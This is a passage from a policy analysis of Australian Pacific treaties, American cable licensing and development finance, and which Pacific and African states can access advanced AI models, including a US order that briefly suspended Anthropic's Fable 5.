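Defenders of the treaties point out that island governments wanted them. Tuvalu's prime minister proposed the Falepili Union in August 2023, and Nauru proposed its own treaty, according to the Australian Government's *National Interest Analysis* (2025). Tuvalu's next prime minister, Feleti Teo, kept the treaty and has emphasised its help with climate adaptation. James Marape, Papua New Guinea's prime minister, says his country keeps its sovereignty and gains security capabilities (PINA's *Historic PNG-Australia Pukpuk Treaty comes into force* (2026)). Napat defended the Nakamal Agreement by saying, "Consultation does not mean permission." The Strategist's *Friends to all* says the Falepili Union gives some security to a country at risk from rising seas, and that other governments in the region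 welcomed it. The Strategist's *What to expect from Australia–PNG defence treaty* (2025) predicts that the Pukpuk Treaty will matter most for disaster relief and for Papua New Guinea's own security problems.

The sovereignty objection is weakest for Tuvalu and Nauru, whose governments asked for a treaty, received benefits they could not easily get elsewhere, and can leave within a year. It is stronger for Vanuatu because Australia withheld benefits until Vanuatu signed, though Vanuatu still obtained better wording. Critics are more persuasive about secrecy. Australia negotiated the Nauru treaty in confidence and held no public consultation before announcing it, so Nauruans could not object to a veto over their phone and banking networks until their government had signed.

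Another argument for the clauses concerns telecommunications and has little to do with China. A government with only a few network engineers can benefit from a second opinion before it signs a 25-year contract. Vanuatu's version serves that purpose best because it entitles the government to technical advice and lets it make the decision itself.

### Can Australian forces use Papua New Guinea's cables?

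RNZ's *Google to build undersea cables in Papua New Guinea* (2025), drawing on the ABC and Reuters, says the Pukpuk Treaty gives Australian defence personnel access to Papua New Guinea's communications systems, including satellite stations and cables. The closest provision in the treaty, Article 11 of Annex B, instead lets Australian personnel "install and operate communication systems", including satellite stations and cables, in Papua New Guinea. This is a right to set up Australia's own equipment, not to access Papua New Guinea's networks.

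This right applies only when both governments agree in writing to use Annex B for a particular defence activity. Otherwise the milder Annex A applies, and the two governments must agree on how visiting forces use the radio spectrum.

Two other provisions come closer to supporting the press claim. Once Annex B is in effect, Article 10 requires Papua New Guinea, after consultation, to let Australian personnel use facilities in its territory, which arguably include cable landing stations. Australia also gets unimpeded access to sites that defence officials from both countries list, and communications is among the permitted uses. Australian forces could therefore enter a landing station, but only if Papua New Guinea first listed it or agreed to an operation that included it.

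No article of the treaty mentions intercepting civilian traffic, but the treaty could make interception easier to arrange. Its definition of a defence organisation covers any agency in the defence portfolio that Australia considers to be doing defence-related work. That portfolio includes the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications. Under Annex B, the Directorate's staff could import a receiving station without inspection and operate it. The station might pick up nearby radio and mobile signals, but it would add little access to international traffic, because the Coral Sea Cable already carries much of that to Sydney, where Australian law applies.

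In March 2026, the Australian parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties recommended ratification in *Report 232* (2026). The treaty came into force on 8 July.

### Do the clauses cover AI and cloud contracts?

None of the four treaties mentions artificial intelligence. Only Vanuatu's lists "digital" infrastructure, which would naturally include a data centre in Port Vila. It is less clear whether the treaty covers a cloud contract with servers in Singapore, because the duty to consult concerns "Vanuatu's critical infrastructure", and those servers would not be Vanuatu's. A ministry's chatbot subscription is even further from the ordinary meaning of infrastructure.

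The table gives a plain reading of how each treaty would treat four kinds of contract with a Chinese company. Only the first row is reasonably certain.

| Contract | Tuvalu | Nauru | Papua New Guinea | Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cable landing station | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement if defence cooperation is at risk | Consultation |
| A government data centre at home | Probably agreement, as cyber security | At least consultation | Agreement if defence cooperation is at risk | Consultation |
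| Government files in a cloud abroad | Arguable, as cyber security | Arguable, as cyber security | Only if it affects defence cooperation | Unclear |
| A ministry's AI subscription | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

The Papua New Guinea clause would now probably apply to a project like the Huawei-built data centre in Port Moresby, with its badly protected switches, provided the defence force or its partners depended on it.

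The clauses for Tuvalu and Nauru apply to any "State or entity", so in principle they cover American companies as well as Chinese ones. On a literal reading, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement for a telecommunications contract with Google or Starlink. Australia would have little reason to object, and the explanatory memorandum welcomes support from "likeminded partners".

Article 4(6) of DFAT's *Fiji-Australia Vuvale Union*, a 2026 text, includes artificial intelligence and quantum computing in "critical infrastructure and technology", alongside telecommunications. The duties are milder than those in Tuvalu's treaty. Both countries must engage third parties in ways that protect their own and the region's security, and each must consult if the other asks in writing. On paper, Fiji could therefore ask for consultations about an Australian AI contract that affected the region's security.

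The contrast with Fiji's text is only weak evidence that the other treaties do not cover AI, because Australia negotiated with different governments and Tuvalu's list of security matters is expressly open-ended. No court can settle what the treaties mean. If Vanuatu bought a Chinese AI system for its tax office and Australia complained, a committee of the two governments would have to decide by consensus whether a tax system is digital infrastructure.

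Australia may have more influence over AI in Vanuatu as a supplier than through the consultation clause. Article 3 of the Nakamal Agreement commits it to provide digital infrastructure and software and to support Vanuatu's move to a cloud-based economy. A ministry that moves its files to a cloud service Australia has paid for will find it easiest to use that service's AI tools.

Papua New Guinea is dealing with AI through less formal arrangements. Its acting communications minister, Peter Tsiamalili, discussed AI governance and cyber security with Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs in Port Moresby in June 2026 (Telecompaper's *PNG and Australia review progress on digital partnership initiatives*). In October the two countries signed a memorandum on telecommunications, digital government and emerging technologies (Telecompaper's *Australia and Papua New Guinea sign telecoms partnership*).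 Ministers also received a briefing on an independent plan for the telecommunications sector by Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator.

### Google's cables for Papua New Guinea

On 11 December 2025, the PNG Department of ICT (2025) announced the Pukpuk Connectivity Initiative, a US$120 million programme for three new undersea cables, one each for the north of the country, the south and the autonomous region of Bougainville. Tsiamalili said Australia would pay the full cost under the Pukpuk Treaty. Earlier that day, he and the Australian and American envoys to Papua New Guinea had met Google in Sydney.

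News reports said that Google would build the cables, but the minister's announcement refers only to talks on Google's role as a partner in the rollout. Google declined to comment. The announcement does not give an owner, capacity, price or completion date, so it is unclear whether the state will own fibre pairs, as it does on the Coral Sea Cable, or only buy capacity from Google.

The link to the treaty is also loose. No article of the Pukpuk Treaty provides money for civilian cables, and the treaty did not enter into force until seven months after Tsiamalili spoke. The money presumably depends on a separate commitment the two governments made alongside the treaty. If so, the cables are part of the political bargain, and leaving the treaty would not automatically end the funding.

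The main benefit for users would be a second route around the coast. Papua New Guinea's domestic traffic relies heavily on Kumul, the network Huawei built with a Chinese loan. New cables to the north and to Bougainville could keep provincial towns online when Kumul breaks. They would also compete with Kumul for customers, which could lower prices but also reduce the income PNG DataCo needs to repay the loan.

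Australia is also expected to pay for another international cable to Papua New Guinea. In November 2025, Google announced a data hub on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, with cables to Australian cities that host important defence bases. Google is therefore becoming a carrier for much of the region, where it also sells AI services.

### Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and the last connections

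Solomon Islands is not a party to any of the four treaties, and it signed a security pact with China in 2022. Australia is still paying for most of its second international cable, Adamasia. The US$72.71 million package breaks down as follows, according to AIFFP:

| Part of the package | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant from AIFFP | US$49.1 million |
| Climate grant, for off-grid power at the landing station | US$1.26 million |
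| Loan | US$22.35 million |

The loan is 31 per cent of the total. The first cable came as a grant with a Solomon Islands contribution, so the second involves new debt to Australia. The second cable should be complete in 2027 and will join Bulikula, a Google cable between Guam and Fiji, so a break in the Coral Sea Cable's single trunk to Sydney would no longer cut off the whole country. Some traffic will then travel on Google's trunk, and traffic that goes through Guam will come under American law.

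As the lender, Australia could refuse a supplier it distrusted, so it could influence this project without a treaty veto. The treaty clauses matter for projects that others finance.

Tuvalu was among the last Forum members to get an undersea cable. The 2024 memorandum on the Falepili Union records that Australia had lobbied its partners for help with the project. On 7 August 2026, the Australian Foreign Minister announced in *All Pacific Islands Forum members now connected by undersea cables* (2026) that every member now had one. Australia had helped deliver more than 10,300 km of new cable with Japan, New Zealand, the United States and Taiwan. It was also supporting second international cables for Tonga, Papua New Guinea, Palau and Solomon Islands.

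Australia's total commitment rose from more than A$450 million in December 2025 to more than A$500 million. That is about what it spent upgrading the Lombrum naval base in Papua New Guinea (Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Australia-PNG Defence Ties*).

The milestone means that each member has at least one cable, but cable service may not reach all its people. In Kiribati, for example, the cable lands only at Tarawa. A household's access to an AI service also depends on mobile coverage and data prices, which the announcement does not cover.

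Ahearn objects in *Who controls the Pacific’s communications?* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026) that Pacific states have limited control over the cables, the platforms that distribute information and the AI systems that increasingly summarise it. Ahearn quotes David Brewster of the Australian National University, who told a forum in Melbourne that American technology companies own a growing share of cables. The objection applies less fully to the region's publicly funded links. The islands' own companies hold the East Micronesia cable, and three governments share the Coral Sea Cable. But the newest connections, like Tonga's, are often branches that depend on a trunk with a different owner.

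## 2025 to 2026: American money and licences with supplier conditions

The United States can influence foreign cables without a treaty like Australia's. It licenses cables that connect to American territory, and its lending and investment agencies finance networks abroad. The licences matter most in the Pacific, where many island cables lead to Guam, Hawaii or American Samoa. None of the main cables laid around Africa since 2018 lands in the United States, so Washington relies on funding there, as it did when it offered training grants to help SubCom win the SeaMeWe-6 contract.

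### How a cable gets an American licence

The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a licence to land a cable between the United States and a foreign country. The FCC grants the licences, with the State Department's approval, and can refuse or revoke one on security grounds. Before deciding, it normally consults a committee of the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, known informally as "Team Telecom". When the FCC (2026) announced new rules in June, every cable application still went through this review.

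Google's Bulikula cable, which links Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and Hawaii with Fiji and French Polynesia, illustrates the process. Google's subsidiary Starfish applied in November 2024. In April 2025 Homeland Security asked the FCC to wait while the committee reviewed the application. On 17 November Google and Starfish signed a national security agreement, a contract setting out their promises to the three departments. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency then asked the FCC to make the licence conditional on those promises, and the FCC granted it on 1 December. If Google breaks a promise, the FCC can fine it or terminate the 25-year licence. In July 2025 the committee had asked for a similar condition on Honomoana, another of Google's Pacific cables (FCC (2025)).

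### What Google promised for Pacific Light

The agreement for Pacific Light, a cable between the United States, Taiwan and the Philippines, shows how detailed these promises can be. Google applied for the licence in August 2020. Many of the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* concern one co-owner, Pacific Light Data Communications, whose four fibre pairs were meant for Hong Kong. Meta, also a co-owner, signed its own agreement, according to the department's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*.

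| Matter | What Google's agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Cutting traffic | Google must be able to interrupt traffic to and from the United States, wholly or partly, within 24 hours of notice |
| Control centres | Any centre that can reach the equipment on the American side must be in the United States, with screened staff |
| Equipment | The departments approve a list of the main components, with each one's maker and model |
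| Contractors | Google gives 30 days' notice of any change, and the departments can refuse it |
| Maintenance | Google gives 15 days' notice of work that alters the equipment, except in an emergency |
| PLDC | It gets no access to equipment between the United States and Taiwan and cannot increase its share |
| Routes abroad | Google may not create the equivalent of a direct link to Hong Kong, and must keep seeking other connection points in Asia |
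| Incidents | Google reports break-ins, outages and attempted attacks within 48 hours |
| Acoustic sensing | The US Navy must approve any use of the undersea fibre to detect sound |

Some of these terms apply far beyond American territory. The equipment list includes repeaters on the seabed towards Taiwan. Google must also offer to brief the departments at least twice a year on its progress in finding connection points in countries such as Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

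The protection is narrower because the agreement defines "domestic communications" as messages between two places in the United States, plus the American part of any message that begins or ends there. Under a definition like this, an email from Tonga to Fiji that only passed through Hawaii would not count. Google must still tell the American government about unauthorised access to anything the cable carries, but the sender's government has no right to be told.

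The agreement gives American agencies a detailed map of the network and a Google security officer they can reach at any hour about law enforcement or national security. Its articles on operations, equipment and access do not authorise the agencies to read traffic; that power comes from surveillance laws such as Section 702. Bulikula's agreement is also public, on the FCC's website, and its terms may differ because Google owns the whole cable.

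### What the 2025 and 2026 rules bar

Until recently, most supplier restrictions came from separate negotiations like the one over Pacific Light. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) turned many of them into general rules, in the first major update since 2001. The rules refer to "foreign adversaries", which are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. They also refer to the Covered List, the FCC's register of equipment and services that it treats as a security risk, including Huawei's.

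The FCC added more rules on 25 June 2026, many of them about terminal equipment, the machines that turn a cable's light into electrical signals and back. These machines used to stand where the cable came ashore, but companies now often put them in data centres far inland. Whoever runs them can disrupt the cable or manipulate its data, yet some of these operators had never needed a licence, according to *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) by the law firm Akin.

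| Subject | 2025 rules | June 2026 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | The FCC presumes that it will refuse any company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction | Owners and operators of terminal equipment also need a licence, which most receive automatically; companies under a foreign adversary's control do not |
| Landing points | The FCC presumes that it will refuse a cable to a foreign adversary country | No change |
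| Equipment | Applicants certify that they will use nothing on the Covered List | No main components from any company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction |
| Contractors | Applicants disclose any foreign-adversary contractors | A ban on them, except for critical repairs at sea |
| Capacity deals | No new deal may let a foreign-adversary company install, own or manage terminal equipment | Customers, and their customers, may not make such a deal with a Covered List company |

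The equipment row matters most for cable builders. The 2025 rule required applicants to check one list, but the 2026 rule excludes HMN Tech whether or not it is listed, because it is a Chinese company. The ban covers design and assembly as well as manufacture, according to law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026). Owners of existing cables can keep the equipment they have and need only certify that they will not add any that is banned.

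A licensee can use a Chinese ship for a critical repair if it tells the FCC within 30 days. This exception is a sensible concession because there are so few repair ships.

A separate order of 30 January 2026 requires nearly all FCC licensees, including cable owners, to declare whether a foreign adversary controls them (Dickerson and Fulling, 2026, *FCC Adopts New Foreign Adversary Attestation and Disclosure Rules*).

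Much of this is not yet in force. The June rules took effect on 25 September, but the FCC (2026) indefinitely postponed a long list of sections, including many of the new licence conditions. It had also postponed parts of the 2025 rules. The White House budget office must first approve the paperwork for most of the new rules.

### Quicker approval for established owners

The June rules also let applicants skip Team Telecom review if they certify that they meet ten standards and the committee does not object within 30 days. One standard is that the applicant already holds a licence, granted since November 2020, with a security agreement attached. Google and Meta can easily meet that standard, but a Pacific cable company applying for its first American licence cannot. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers expect the process to favour companies with simple, stable ownership over cables with many partners.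 That would strengthen Google's position as an owner of trunk cables in the Pacific.

Another standard forbids any connection, even through a branch, to a cable that a foreign-adversary company owns or operates. If an island government let a Chinese company own its branch, the trunk's owner could lose its quick approval.

AI is part of the FCC's reasoning. *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), the draft of the June order, calls cables critical infrastructure for AI. It cites a January 2026 letter from the AI developer Anthropic on the risks that come with growing demand for bandwidth.

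INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association, asked the FCC not to turn the fast-track standards into conditions for everyone, and to measure what the existing rules cost before adding more. In *Undersea Cables, Hyperscalers, and National Security*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Salgado argues that Team Telecom uses licensing to impose conditions unrelated to the cable. The Pacific Light clause on finding new connection points across Asia is a fair example, since it governs Google's wider network. Neither objection concerns the small states at the other end of the cables, whose interests the licensing process does not formally represent.

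### What the licences mean for an island state

Tuvalu's cable joins Bulikula at a branching point between Fiji and Guam. The state-owned Tuvalu Telecommunications Corporation owns the branch, and the FCC's notice describes how it gets onward service: it negotiates a long-term right to unlit fibre on Google's trunk as far as Suva. Each pair on the trunk can carry at least 6 Tbit/s, so a single pair would give Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people

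6,000,000 Mbit/s ÷ 10,000 = 600 Mbit/s each

American rules probably limit what equipment Tuvalu can buy, even though its traffic comes ashore in Fiji. Unlit fibre needs terminal equipment at both ends, and the June rules require a licensee to make sure that nobody, including its customers, adds Chinese-made main components to the licensed cable. Google would therefore probably have to stop Tuvalu from using Chinese terminal equipment on that fibre, although neither end is in the United States. Read literally, the rules would also require Tuvalu's company to get the FCC's automatic licence, with an annual capacity report and a cybersecurity plan, because it would operate equipment on a cable that lands in Guam. It is unclear whether the FCC would apply the rule to equipment in Funafuti and Suva.

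Other states' traffic does land on American soil. Nauru, Kiribati and Kosrae connect through Guam, and one of Tonga's two cables leads to Hawaii and Oregon. The FCC's *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016* lists a July 2020 licence for a cable that reaches Fiji, Samoa, Tokelau and Kiribati. The licence binds its holder, and the island governments are not parties to it. If the agreement behind one of these licences contains a cut-off clause like Pacific Light's, using that clause would harm Tarawa, which has one cable, far more than Taiwan, which has many. No published case shows the United States using such a clause against a Pacific state.

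Solomon Islands' second cable is also due to connect to Bulikula, but the licence, as revised in February 2026, lists planned branches only for Tuvalu and American Samoa, so Google may have to apply to the FCC again. Approval could be quick, since Google got permission for the American Samoan branching unit the day it applied, but Hawaiki's owner waited a year for permission to attach Tonga.

An analysis from CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, argues that American regulation and commercial interests dominate Pacific telecommunications. The Bulikula licence partly supports this, since Google owns the whole trunk and the American government has leverage over Google. But Australia led most of the interventions against Chinese builders in the region, and Tuvalu and Tonga own their branches of the cable.

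### American money for African networks

The largest 2026 deal concerns WIOCC, which development banks once financed to sell capacity on EASSy. On 3 September, WIOCC Group (2026) announced an agreement for US$300 million from the Africa Finance Corporation, an infrastructure lender with 48 member countries, and Vision Invest, a Saudi infrastructure company. On 16 September, the DFC, the American government's development lender and investor, said it would put in up to US$155 million alongside them. If the DFC's money is additional, the total is up to US$455 million.

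WIOCC plans to spend its new capital on data centres, land fibre and more undersea capacity. CAPE IV, a private-equity fund, will sell its entire stake in WIOCC when the deal closes, according to Telecompaper's *WIOCC Group secures backing from AFC, Vision Invest and US DFC*. It is unclear from the announcements whether any of the US$455 million will be used to buy out that fund.

*US agency to invest $155 million in African digital infrastructure firm WIOCC* (Miriri, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes the DFC's chief executive, Ben Black, as saying that the agency is "committed to winning the AI race for America". The DFC also described its investment in WIOCC as support for American hyperscalers. A 2025 executive order directs US agencies to promote American AI, cloud, data-centre and networking technology abroad.

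The DFC had earlier invested US$50 million in Cassava Technologies, another pan-African digital infrastructure company, again partly to help American technology firms expand in Africa. The figure comes from Huang and Niu (2026), *美国政策性金融机构DFC押注非洲数字基建，争夺的究竟是什么？*, an opinion article by two Shanghai scholars in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article does not date the deal.

Africell, the only American-owned mobile operator in Africa, announced a loan of US$99.6 million from the US Export-Import Bank on 11 September. It has 15 million customers in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gambia and Sierra Leone.

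USTDA is paying for a feasibility study on extending Medusa, a Mediterranean cable, down Africa's Atlantic coast to as many as 22 countries. Its partner is AFR-IX Telecom, the company behind Medusa. The study is the smallest of the commitments, though USTDA did not publish its cost. It may still affect a cable's design the most, because a study that specifies equipment can narrow the choice of supplier before anyone calls for bids.

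### Which supplier conditions are public?

| Deal | Published | From unnamed sources or a draft | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa study, by December 2025 | American companies carry out the study, which is to recommend American standards and alternatives to "untrusted" suppliers | Nothing | Whether the builder must follow the advice |
| Cassava, before September 2026 | The aim of helping American firms | Nothing | Any supplier condition |
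| Africell loan, 11 September 2026 | Africell will use it for American and European technology in Angola | The aim of countering Huawei; "American and allied suppliers" | Whether the contract bans Huawei |
| WIOCC stake, 16 September 2026 | "Trusted networks" that support American companies | Nothing | Any supplier condition |

The $100 million American loan to Africell comes closest to having a published supplier condition. Reuters' *Trump administration to lend $100 million to Africell, countering Huawei in Africa* (2026) relied on one unnamed person and a draft press release. Africell's public statement, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration lends $100M to US-owned cell phone network in Africa* (2026), then confirmed most of the wording about suppliers. The loan resembles China Eximbank's tied loans but is less restrictive in one way, because European companies can also benefit.

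The loan may not have changed Africell's choice of supplier much. The company had already bought equipment from HP, Nokia, Dell and Oracle for a data centre in Angola, and it got a US$100 million loan from the DFC's predecessor in 2018. Huawei has about 52 per cent of Africa's 5G infrastructure market, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters, so one operator's purchases in one country will barely reduce its share.

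Wendy Sherman, then the US deputy secretary of state, warned after visiting Africell's Angolan offices in 2022 that countries choosing Huawei were "potentially giving up their sovereignty". A similar concern applies to Africell, which holds its customers' call and location records and whose American owners are subject to American law. An Angolan ministry that wants to keep such records from every foreign government has no obvious reason to prefer one company over the other.

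The main uncertainty for WIOCC is what "trusted" means. WIOCC runs an open-access business and belongs to the 2Africa consortium alongside China Mobile. If "trusted" only means that WIOCC must buy Western equipment, it can keep that model. If WIOCC must also refuse Chinese cloud companies as tenants in its data centres, that requirement conflicts with the open-access principle it said on 3 September it would keep.

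### What a shareholder can do that a lender cannot

A lender's influence comes from the loan contract. The contract can specify what the borrower buys with the loan, but such conditions usually don't cover the borrower's other spending, and the lender's influence ends when the borrower repays. Many borrowers can also refinance with another lender if the first becomes too demanding.

A shareholder can vote until it sells its shares, and it often negotiates a board seat, early access to the accounts and plans, and vetoes over large decisions. Such a veto could cover a new main supplier, a sale of shares to a Chinese investor or the purchase of a stake in another cable. A shareholder can therefore influence what equipment WIOCC buys with its own profits in ten years' time, which a lender financing particular purchases could not do through its loan.

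The size of the DFC's stake is not public. If the company is worth *V* after the new money arrives, the stake is

US$155 million ÷ *V*

In many countries, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block changes to a company's constitution. The DFC would reach a quarter only if WIOCC were worth US$620 million or less. If WIOCC were worth US$1 billion, the DFC would hold 15.5 per cent and could get a veto only by negotiating one in a contract. The other shareholders, who include African telecommunications operators and development lenders, could outvote it.

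Equity is riskier for the DFC than a loan, because if WIOCC fails, its lenders get paid first and the DFC may get nothing. A loan would also earn steady interest while the company is healthy. Equity helps WIOCC because it has no instalments to pay on that money while it builds.

The stake probably gives the American government little new ability to watch African traffic. A minority shareholder has no right to the company's customer data, and encryption hides most of what crosses a cable. The government's influence is mainly over who builds the network and who can buy into it.

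The DFC can now make more deals of this kind. According to Jim Kelly, a senior DFC official, in allAfrica's *US DFC Commits $14.5bn to Investments Across Africa* (2026), the agency's mandate, renewed in December 2025, raises its investment ceiling from US$60 billion to US$205 billion and gives it more freedom to invest beyond ordinary loans. Kelly called the WIOCC stake the agency's largest equity commitment so far, but it is only about 1 per cent of the DFC's US$14.5 billion in African commitments. In the Daily Maverick analysis *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town*, Schutters (2026) sees Washington turning development finance into a main instrument of commercial diplomacy.

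### European money and the Chinese response

The European Union finances similar infrastructure through Global Gateway, launched in December 2021 to raise up to €300 billion by 2027. Global Gateway has supported the original Medusa cable in the Mediterranean, and USTDA is now studying its extension. AFR-IX's chief executive, Norman Albi, welcomed the United States as an additional partner. Global Gateway lists security among its principles, but bidders cannot tell from a general principle which suppliers a particular contract excludes. For an African government, the practical difference between European and American funding may be small, since both steer projects away from Chinese builders. However, the DFC, unlike Global Gateway, also has the stated aim of helping American hyperscalers.

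Huawei and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the Africell loan. The fullest Chinese reaction is Huang and Niu's article, which gives their own views, not the government's. They think the DFC chose equity because it wanted to help run the business as well as build it. They argue that whoever helps build cables and data centres finds it easier to sell cloud services, computing power and software afterwards.

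Huang and Niu recommend that China copy much of this approach. Chinese banks have mostly financed equipment orders and construction. Huang and Niu want more equity, insurance and local-currency finance, as well as finance for whole groups of linked projects and more joint ventures with African companies.

China has tried part of this before, through China Unicom's share in the SAIL cable, though a Chinese state loan paid for most of that project. If Chinese investors did start buying into African operators, the most valuable right a DFC stake could carry might be a veto over new shareholders.

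## 2025 to 2026: which states are offered advanced AI

By August 2026 every member of the Pacific Islands Forum had an undersea cable. Whether people there can use a strong AI model also depends on AI companies, which choose the countries and sometimes the individual customers they serve, and on the US government, which has restricted both chips and models. Where models are available, how much use people can make of them depends on price, means of payment and language.

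### Country lists

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the places they serve. The table compares Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as of April 2026, with OpenAI's list for its API, as of June 2026.

| Places | Claude | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji, Kiribati, Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu, Vanuatu | Yes | Yes |
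| 45 African states, including Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Togo | Yes | Yes |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan | No | Yes |
| Cook Islands, Niue | No | No |

The nine African states without Claude have about 360 million people, nearly a quarter of the continent's population. Anthropic does not explain each omission, but the United States has sanctioned people or organisations in all nine in recent years. The sanctions are probably the reason, though American law does not seem to require the omissions, since OpenAI, also an American company, serves all nine.

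Niue and the Cook Islands may be missing by oversight. They govern themselves in free association with New Zealand, which is on both companies' lists, so the companies may treat their users as New Zealanders. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* separately lists territories such as Aruba and Bermuda that its API list leaves out, so the chatbot is available in some places where developers cannot buy the API. Google's 2025 list for its Gemini API was longer than either company's and included Niue, the Cook Islands and the nine African states.

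The lists of countries where Claude is available have little to do with undersea cables. Somalia and Sudan have cables but not Claude. Nauru and Tuvalu were among the 95 countries on the list that VentureBeat reported in 2023, years before either had a cable. Canada, which has many cables, was not on that list.

Access to Claude depends on a company's ownership as well as its location. Anthropic has long barred use from China and some other places, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. A Chinese construction firm's Zambian subsidiary therefore cannot use Claude, although Zambia is a supported country. Read literally,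 the rule also excludes a Kenyan company with a majority owner in Ethiopia, which is unsupported, though this is unlikely to have been the rule's purpose.

Some customers buy through a cloud company that has its own rules. Microsoft offered a preview of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in every country where Microsoft manages billing itself, except Belarus and Russia. The model ran in the eastern United States or Sweden, so an African ministry that bought it through Microsoft would have sent its questions to one of those two countries.

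### Models for selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all based in the United States, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Cisco and the bank JPMorganChase.

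In June the programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members are in "more than 15 countries" but doesn't name them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that the Financial Times listed fifteen countries, citing one person familiar with the matter. The list includes Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and nine European countries, but no African or Pacific island state. Because the list is unofficial and "more than 15" leaves room for others, an African member is possible, but none is on the public record.

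Anthropic's way of choosing partners works against small states. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The twelve Pacific states in the table have fewer than 15 million people in total, and only four African states have more than 100 million each. A phone company that connects all of Vanuatu is vital to the country, but an attack on it would affect far fewer than 100 million people.

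Graham Lee, chief executive of South Africa's Capitec, told TechCentral in April that the bank had applied for access to Anthropic's Mythos, had passed a first check with Amazon's cloud business and was talking to Anthropic directly. It is unclear whether Anthropic accepted the bank. Capitec is South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, and its payment service can reach 24 million people, according to EBANX, a payments company that works with it. That is about a quarter of the 100 million that Anthropic estimated for most partners. Standard Bank, also a large South African bank, was following Mythos through public information and its security suppliers. European banks were in much the same position that month, so the exclusion was not limited to Africa.

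Lee thought defenders should get such a model before attackers do. He also said that banks once had months to fix a newly discovered flaw, then weeks, and that the time is still shrinking. Organisations outside the programme have to make the same repairs with weaker tools.

Outsiders get some of the benefit, because when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a flaw, customers in Port Vila receive the update too. These updates don't help with software that only one country uses, such as a tax portal written for a single ministry. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced a partial remedy, under which customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can have the Mythos 5 model scan their code for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as open to vetted organisations that apply. A Pacific government can therefore ask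 for access if it has staff who can manage the application and act on what the model finds.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government interrupted access to a model already on general sale. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including the company's own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because that was the only way to comply at once. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

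The letter did not detail the government's concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understood the government to have learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been relaxed, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide (Fortune, 2026). Access to Mythos 5 was restored to a set of American organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

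A ministry in Nuku'alofa would have lost Fable 5 for about 18 days, longer than the 15-day blackout that a country with two independent cables might expect once in 24 years. The loss was far milder than a blackout, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working. But a second cable, a Tongan licence or a treaty with Australia would not have helped. The order did not single out poor states, since it treated users in Sydney and Honiara the same way.

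Customers who use Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can detect attempts to get around the safeguards. A ministry that wants a strict no-retention contract may have to use a weaker model.

### Price and payment

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters in English. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at US$10 per million tokens of input and US$50 per million of output. A hundred-page law of 300 KB comes to about 75,000 tokens, so a summary of 1,000 tokens costs

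75,000 × US$10 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1,000 × US$50 ÷ 1,000,000 = US$0.80

The cable's share of that cost is tiny. A 1 Mbit/s line used at full capacity all month carries about 324 GB. At the wholesale price of US$61 a month that the Federated States of Micronesia came to pay, sending the law abroad costs about 0.006 US cents, or about 1/14,000 of the cost of the model. Even at the US$700 that Kiribati paid in 2016, the model would cost about 1,200 times as much as the bandwidth. Retail customers pay far more than wholesale prices and no line runs at full capacity all month, but neither factor raises the cost of bandwidth enough to match that of the model.

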